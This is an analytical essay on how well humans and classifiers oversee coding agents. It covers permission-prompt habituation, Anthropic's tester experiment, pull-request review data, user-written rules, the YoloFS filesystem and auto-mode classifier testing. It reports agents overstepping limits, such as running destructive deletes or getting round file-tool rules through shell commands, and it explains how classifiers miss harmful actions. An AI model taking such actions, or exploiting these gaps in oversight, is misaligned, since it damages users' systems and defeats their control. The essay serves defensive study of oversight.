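Dangerous permission prompts are probably rarer still. If an agent attempts something seriously harmful once in 1,000 sessions, and each session has 30 prompts, only one prompt in 30,000 (0.003%) is dangerous. But we can't assume the trend from the game extends to these prompts, because reading one short command is very different from searching a cluttered picture. A developer who knows the command may recognise it at once.

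Psychologists also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Earlier studies suggested that people become biased towards answering "nothing there", fail to look directly at the target, or look at it and dismiss it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to find a T among Ls and checked after one in four trials whether their minds had wandered. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare, though the researchers still think rarity has some effect of its own.

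If they are right, the three processes overlap, since a long run of harmless prompts could bore a developer into thinking about other work. They still make different predictions:

| Process | What makes people miss more | When they should do better |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Habituation | Seeing many similar prompts | After a break, or when a prompt looks different |
| Complacency | Having other work to attend to | When the other work stops |
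| Rare-target effect | A very low share of dangerous prompts | When dangerous prompts become more common |

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on permission prompts, with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not that it was about permission prompts.

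Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands past the auto mode classifier. It published the totals and the two counts where only one side stopped the command, and the other counts follow by subtraction:

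| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier blocked alone.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

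#### Was repetition the cause?

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation and resembles the results of earlier experiments that Vance and colleagues summarise. In one, after people had seen a dialog many times in quick succession, only 14% immediately noticed that its text had changed. In another, showing a dialog more often cut the share who noticed a change to about a third.

But each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and refuse 25% of dangerous commands, while the rest are hasty and refuse 5%. If that mix of testers sees the command early, 17% refuse it. If only hasty testers reach 50 prompts, only 5% of those who see it late refuse it, even though nobody's attention has changed. Anthropic doesn't say how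 many testers were in the late group or how it chose when to show the command.

Repetition within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may have brought habits from other software. Others may not have understood the command, or understood it but didn't care, since they were working in a test environment. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which can be sensible.

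Anthropic could have separated these explanations by asking testers afterwards whether the same commands were safe. If 90% had recognised the danger, inattention or indifference would be the main problem. If only 30% had, many would have approved the command even after reading it carefully.

We also don't know how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, those who saw a dangerous command late in a session were only slightly more likely to refuse it than a harmless one.

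#### Would developers do better?

Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and know what the commands might affect, so they may well do better than the testers. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands they saw were clearly dangerous. Dangerous commands in real work can look routine, as `terraform destroy` did to Grigorev, and are much rarer than one per session.

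Anthropic published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in people doing poorly and the classifier doing well. The vendor recorded the approvals, which makes the result more credible, but Anthropic doesn't say who chose the commands. If the dangers were obvious, they may have been easier for the classifier to catch than subtle ones.

Still, 89% isn't far too high, since the classifier caught 83% of the real actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Anthropic found those actions partly by looking for sessions in which an employee had refused an action. So developers doing real work catch some dangerous actions, but we can't tell from this what share they catch.

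Even if developers caught four times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 54%. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands most of the time, but weaker evidence that repeated approval is the reason.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe commands, but that such a high rate suggests many users are approving them reflexively.

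The approval rate alone is very weak evidence that repeated approval wears down attention. Suppose again that one prompt in 30,000 is seriously dangerous, so 300,000 prompts include ten such prompts. A perfect reviewer who refused only those ten would approve 99.997% of prompts, while someone who never read any of them would approve 100%.

Users who approve 97% would refuse 9,000 of the 300,000 commands. Nearly all of these refusals must be for reasons other than serious danger, such as disliking the agent's approach. To tell whether users are paying attention to danger, we'd need to know how many of the ten dangerous commands they refused.

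The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals more than halved, but this could be because users became less attentive, agents proposed fewer unwanted actions, or the mix of users changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it measured the two rates the same way.

Some people also approve dangerous commands after reading them. A prompt may contain too little information, as in some of Zhong and colleagues' reports, or a long one-line command that is hard to interpret. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected. Others read only part of the request. In the survey, 31.8% focused on the file named in the request and 25.2% on the command or title. Someone who always reads this way may miss a dangerous option at the end of a command even if their attention hasn't declined.

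### Reviewers of agents' pull requests

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time, unlike Anthropic's experiment. It studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. All the repositories were on GitHub and had at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

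Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order, then combined them into ten groups by experience, from first reviews to latest:

| | First group | Last group |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

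The remaining reviews, 61% in the first group and 52% in the last, neither approved the change nor formally asked for changes.

Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, a smaller shift than comparing the beginning and end shows. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, had too much work, or had become habituated. They favour habituation under a growing workload, but say they can't rule out that the agents' code had improved.

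#### Better agents

All four main agents in the study were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. If the code improved, reviewers should have approved more of it.

They give two pieces of evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Reviewers' approval rates also rose by similar amounts for three different agents (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points), which suggests that something about the reviewers had changed.

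Neither is very strong. Experience is hard to separate from time because each person's experience increases as the months pass, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. All three agents may also have improved over those months, or reviewers' teams may have learned which tasks agents do well.

A comparison with human pull requests rules out a general rise in leniency. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's in the same repositories. The rate for agents had risen to 41.7% by July, while the rate for people had fallen to 29.1% by June. But reviewers could have approved more of the agents' work because it had improved or because they had stopped looking at it closely.

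Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller changes to check. The changes may still have contained fewer mistakes.

#### Workload

The median time between an agent opening a pull request and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. This includes the time the request spent waiting, so reviewers could have responded later and still spent less time reading.

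A growing backlog might lead reviewers to approve changes just to clear it. If so, we'd expect approval to rise most among reviewers whose response times rose most. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between response time and approval (0.08), and even that could easily be due to chance. But response time is a poor measure of workload, so this doesn't rule out backlog as an explanation.

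#### Habituation

The main evidence for habituation is the 22% fall in comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left an average of 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those whose rate barely changed left about as many. Yu and colleagues argue that if reviewers had only come to trust the agents, they would have approved more but still inspected the code as closely.

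Reviewers comment when they find something to comment on, so if an agent makes fewer mistakes, even a reviewer who reads every line will approve more changes and write fewer comments.

The rise in approvals could account for much of the fall in comments per review. If approving reviews contain no comments and all others average 1.4, the rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% lowers the overall average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, nearly the whole drop to 0.79. If approving reviews average half a comment each, the rise explains about half of the drop. In either case, reviewers may have looked just as carefully as before.

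So habituation may have contributed, but the study can't show how much. The most useful missing figure is the share of approved changes that turned out to contain serious bugs. If that share had risen as approvals rose, it would be much more likely that developers had become less careful.

The results also may not apply to permission prompts. Wu and colleagues note that research on permission prompts has developed separately from research on pull request review, and their own survey found little link between how carefully respondents handled each. Permission prompts are more alike than pull requests are, so habituation to them could well be stronger.

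### Over-trust without a change of mind

Vance and colleagues' study shows how much people's behaviour can differ from their beliefs. Students who saw unchanging warnings accepted 13% of risky apps at the start and 45% at the end. Yet at the end, the students in all groups rated their concern about the risky permissions at an average of 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones. The researchers didn't measure concern at the start, so some of it may have faded, but the students clearly hadn't decided that the risky permissions were fine.

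The same could happen to a developer who thinks agents are dangerous. Suppose that they answer every prompt themselves, and that at first they catch 80% of dangerous commands:

| Share of dangerous commands caught | Share let through | Harm compared with the start |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 80% | 20% | 1 times |
| 55% | 45% | 2.3 times |
| 13.6% | 86.4% | 4.3 times |
| 5% | 95% | 4.8 times |
| 0% | 100% | 5 times |

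The expected harm can therefore increase as much as fivefold while the agent, the settings and the developer's opinion of the agent stay the same. In the last row, the prompts protect the developer no better than bypass mode would.

If a developer starts out catching a share *d* of dangerous commands, lost attention can multiply the harm by at most 1/(1 − *d*). The limit is ten times for someone who catches 90%, but only 1.2 times for someone who catches 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early on. The more carefully a developer reads the prompts at first, the more habituation can increase the harm.

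Reliance can grow beyond this limit if the developer still believes that the approval prompts are a good safeguard. They might give the agent production access because they approve every command, and any harmful command they miss could then do more damage. They would have judged the agent correctly but overestimated how well they were checking it.

A careless "yes" can also apply to later actions if the developer chooses "don't ask again". Some experimental systems predict a user's decisions from past ones. Salerno and colleagues warn against using repeated approvals this way, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

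Neither a survey nor a settings log would reveal this kind of over-trust. The developer could truthfully say they don't trust the agent, and the log would show they had used Manual mode all year.

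## What helps developers trust agents only as far as they should?

Over-trust can shrink if developers get better at judging which actions to approve, or if their tools change so that a bad judgement does less harm. Better judgement takes attention, which developers who click through approval prompts have already lost. A safeguard that works without their attention can protect them immediately, but it may also hide how often they need it.

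### Fewer and larger decisions

When an agent presents a plan, the developer makes one decision about the whole task instead of one for every command. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users scrutinise plans more than prompts.

The gap could arise even if users review plans no more carefully than single steps, because a plan contains more to disagree with. Suppose users object to 3% of an agent's steps, whether they see them singly or in a plan, and reject any plan containing a step they object to. They would then reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97^16). Objections probably cluster, so a real plan might need more than 16 steps to reach that rate, but many tasks have more than 16.

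Rejecting a plan is also milder than refusing a command. In Anthropic's description of the plan dialog, the user rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then tells Claude what to change. Someone who likes nearly all of a plan will choose that answer to fix the rest. People who ask for a plan are also likely to be the ones who want to read it.

Developers may still read plans more carefully than permission prompts. Plans appear less often, so developers have less chance to get used to them, and they find something to change often enough to keep looking. It is unknown whether they also notice dangerous steps. Anthropic could test this by adding a dangerous step to some plans and counting how many are rejected, as it did with permission prompts.

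The main weakness of plan approval is that the agent chooses most of its commands after the user has approved the plan. Grigorev would surely have approved a plan to delete only the newly created resources, since he had asked for that, but the agent suggested `terraform destroy` partway through the work.

Approving a plan in Claude Code can also loosen the checks that follow. The first option is "Yes, and use auto mode", but in a session started with bypass mode enabled, that option switches the session to bypass mode instead. A developer who wants to check individual edits has to pick the second option. A compromise is to write a long plan but let the agent carry out only a few steps at a time. Two of the developers Huang and colleagues observed did this.

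### Prompts that are harder to ignore

In the app-store experiment described earlier, changing a warning's appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline, so changing the appearance of permission prompts might also help. People habituate more strongly to security warnings than to ordinary software messages, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), so developers probably need the help.

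The evidence for varied warnings is less solid than that one experiment suggests. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, concludes that varied warnings slow habituation but eventually lose their effect too. A 2019 study by Busse and colleagues repeated earlier work on habituation to warnings, with a payment added, and apparently couldn't reproduce the original data, according to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026). *APOLLO*, a paper on detecting phishing emails, also reports that as of 2024 no browser or email program was known to vary its phishing warnings in this way.

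Random variation would keep developers looking at prompts without showing them which ones matter. A distinct prompt design for commands that delete or publish something would be more useful, but the harness has to recognise those commands. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete a file with `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other commands. If a script deletes files and the harness doesn't detect it, the prompt will have the design used for harmless commands, which may reassure the developer.

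A forced pause is simpler. In a study by Petelka and colleagues that *SoK* summarises, fewer people fell for phishing when they had to wait a few seconds before they could click a link in an email. A three-second pause on each of 30 prompts adds 90 seconds to a session, nearly as much as the expected loss of 1.7 minutes in the earlier example with a good backup. Pausing only on the one or two prompts that might delete something adds at most six seconds, but again the harness has to identify those prompts.

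There doesn't seem to be a published trial of varied prompts or forced pauses with coding agents.

### Planted tests with feedback

Some airport X-ray systems insert the image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag and then notify the screener that it was a test. A harness could similarly show the developer a fake dangerous command occasionally, without running anything, and then display whether they caught it.

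Planted tests would make dangerous-looking prompts less rare. One test per 100 prompts would raise their share from perhaps one in 30,000 to about 1%. If developers performed like the people who searched images in Wolfe and colleagues' study, they would still miss 30% of them. Lowering the miss rate to 7% would require half of all prompts to be tests, which developers wouldn't put up with.

The feedback may help more than the extra vigilance, because it would give developers an estimate of their own catch rate. Suppose a developer sees 20 planted commands and refuses eight. Their estimated catch rate for such commands is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%. Even this imprecise estimate would show someone who had assumed 90% that they catch far fewer than they thought. At one test per 100 prompts and 30 prompts per session, 20 tests would take about 67 sessions, or three and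 a half weeks for someone who runs 1,000 sessions a year.

The tests would have to resemble real dangers in that developer's project, or the developer would learn to spot fakes. They could also backfire if developers began to assume that every alarming prompt was a test.

Anthropic's experiment measured its 1,053 testers but did not train them. No published trial seems to have given users of coding agents repeated tests with feedback.

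### Rules written in advance

With a rule, a developer decides once, with time to think, and the harness applies the decision. That should protect them if their attention later slips. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this idea in the experiment mentioned earlier, with 113 people who didn't work in software.

Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and spending. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan compared three set-ups:

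- Manual approval: the participant allowed or refused every action.
- Model review: a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far.
- Own rules: the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

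| | Manual approval | Model review | Own rules |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved everything by hand (95% interval 8 to 32). The gap with model review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

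#### Why the rules did so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. Of the 245 times the assistant went too far in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts. Participants approved 133 of these, which made up 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

That explains why the rules weren't better than manual approval, but not why they were worse. People with their own rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% under manual approval and 46% under model review. "Never" rules may explain part of the difference, because they had already blocked some of the actions people disliked most. But even if we count every automatic block as a refusal, 60% of overreaching actions went through.

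Yan's data don't establish the cause. Perhaps choosing "ask" felt like taking a precaution, and each prompt seemed to show that it was working. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so feeling in control was no guide to how well they were protected. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts that concerned something they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

Firmer rules would have worked much better for private information. None of the day's tasks required reading it, so "never" would have blocked both attempts to do so without interfering with the work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. Their choice was reasonable, since they couldn't have known that the tasks wouldn't require private information. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks did require.

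The study took about 11 minutes, with nothing real at stake. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar in the original randomised sample. Developers should do better, since they understand the consequences and can write much narrower rules than "deleting things", but they face the same temptation to choose "ask".

#### What developers can usefully forbid

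Rules based on a command's wording are easy to get around. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the harness's rules covered its own file tools but not shell commands, so an agent that was refused permission to delete a file with a file tool could delete it with a shell command. Rules that allow a command can be too narrow or too broad. Codex, for example, wrapped a simple text replacement in a long script, and its commands were up to 330 characters long. If a developer chose "Don't ask again" for that exact script, the rule would never apply again, but choosing it for the editing command inside the script would let the agent change any file.

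Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues observe that each "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and they found no product with a principled way to narrow it again. Claude Code's auto mode now does this in one respect, by suspending rules broad enough to run any program until the user leaves the mode. Having a model write the rules is only a partial solution. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose generated rules covered only about 71% of what was needed.

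A rule protects best when it leaves no further decision to make and applies to the thing at risk, such as a folder or a cloud account, no matter which command the agent uses to reach it.

### Changes that wait for approval

YoloFS, the filesystem described earlier, stores an agent's changes separately and leaves the real files as they were until the user accepts the changes. After each command, it gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. At the end, the user sees the overall changes, and only the user can accept or discard them.

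Undo can't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS pauses a command before it reads a sensitive file and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. A developer can easily judge whether a build script should read their login key, but the command that started the build would have looked harmless. If the developer doesn't answer, YoloFS blocks the read.

In Zhong and colleagues' 11 tests with hidden damage, Claude Code undid the damage in eight using YoloFS, but prevented it in only one without YoloFS. It had no instructions to look for damage. In one task, it ran a code formatter, saw from the list that two documentation files were gone, went back to the previous snapshot and then read the script.

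The other three show that a list of changes isn't always enough. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. In the other two, Claude treated the overwriting of settings files as expected behavior.

A user could still have rejected these changes, but in these tests a program answered the prompts, and each task had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A missing source folder stands out in a list of three changes, but it might not in a list of 300 at the end of a long session, when the developer wants to accept the work and stop. People could start clicking through the final review as they do other dialogs, though it would at least appear only once per session and describe effects rather than commands.

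YoloFS also reduced interruptions on 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation:

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code alone |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% |
| User interactions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Interactions per task inside the project | 0 | 0.8 |
| Interactions per task outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never needed to ask for permission because it could undo everything. Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox and asks for permission when a command has to run outside it, also averaged 0.4.

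Some developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted something close to this before they gave agents more autonomy. It improves their judgement by showing them the effects of the agent's actions, and it makes a careless approval during the work harmless. However, the protection depends entirely on their final decision to accept the changes, and YoloFS so far runs only on Linux.

### Automated review

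Auto mode goes further and takes most approvals away from the developer. The developer still has to say what the agent may do, deal with blocked actions and check the finished work.

The first of these has also become a safety control. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. So a developer who gives loose instructions may weaken the check without knowing it. Anthropic says the user has to name the action and the branch to get a blocked force push approved, since "you can force-push" is too vague.

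Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and withholds tool results in case they contain planted instructions. As a result, when an agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

#### Trust in something the user rarely sees fail

Auto mode lets a developer rely on a classifier instead of trusting the agent with every action. If an agent attempts serious harm once per 1,000 sessions and the classifier misses 17% of those attempts, as it did in Anthropic's early test, serious harm gets through about once in 5,900 sessions. For a developer who runs 1,000 sessions a year, that is once every nearly six years on average.

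The developer does see the classifier's false alarms. If the classifier reviews 30 actions per session and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, 1,000 sessions will produce about 120 wrong blocks and at most one correct one. Claude Code announces and lists blocked actions, but a wrongly allowed action looks the same as any other. The developer could easily conclude that the classifier is too strict and start adding exceptions, even though it misses one dangerous action in six. Wang and colleagues make the related point that users can't calibrate their trust in automatic safeguards they can't perceive.

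Companies can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much damage the blocks prevent. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with the figures above, wrong blocks alone would affect about 11% of sessions. Some blocks clearly matter. At Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and delete training jobs in progress. Companies can't tell from a count of blocks how many prevented damage like this.

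Developers couldn't fix this by reading what the classifier lets through. The classifier has two stages, a quick filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. On Anthropic's figures, the slower check clears about 8% of ordinary actions and accounts for about 60% of the misses. A list of the actions it clears would therefore contain most of the misses and only two or three entries per session. But with one dangerous attempt per 1,000 sessions, only about one entry in 23,000 would be a real miss, so the list would be as hard to read attentively as the original prompts.

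#### Testing the classifier instead

Planted tests have been more useful with a classifier, because it doesn't get bored or annoyed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted made-up attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones the classifier had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

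Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for real work, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Any such figure also goes out of date when the classifier or the agent changes. Still, a measured miss rate gives developers a better basis for trust than not having had an incident themselves.

A developer can run a smaller test in a disposable copy of a project by giving vague instructions that could lead the agent to delete something worthless outside the task. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and the misses are independent, ten attempted deletions that reach it have an 84% chance of exposing at least one miss. This test reveals little about dangers the developer hasn't thought of. Keeping the production password out of the agent's reach protects the database even if neither the developer nor the classifier notices a dangerous action.
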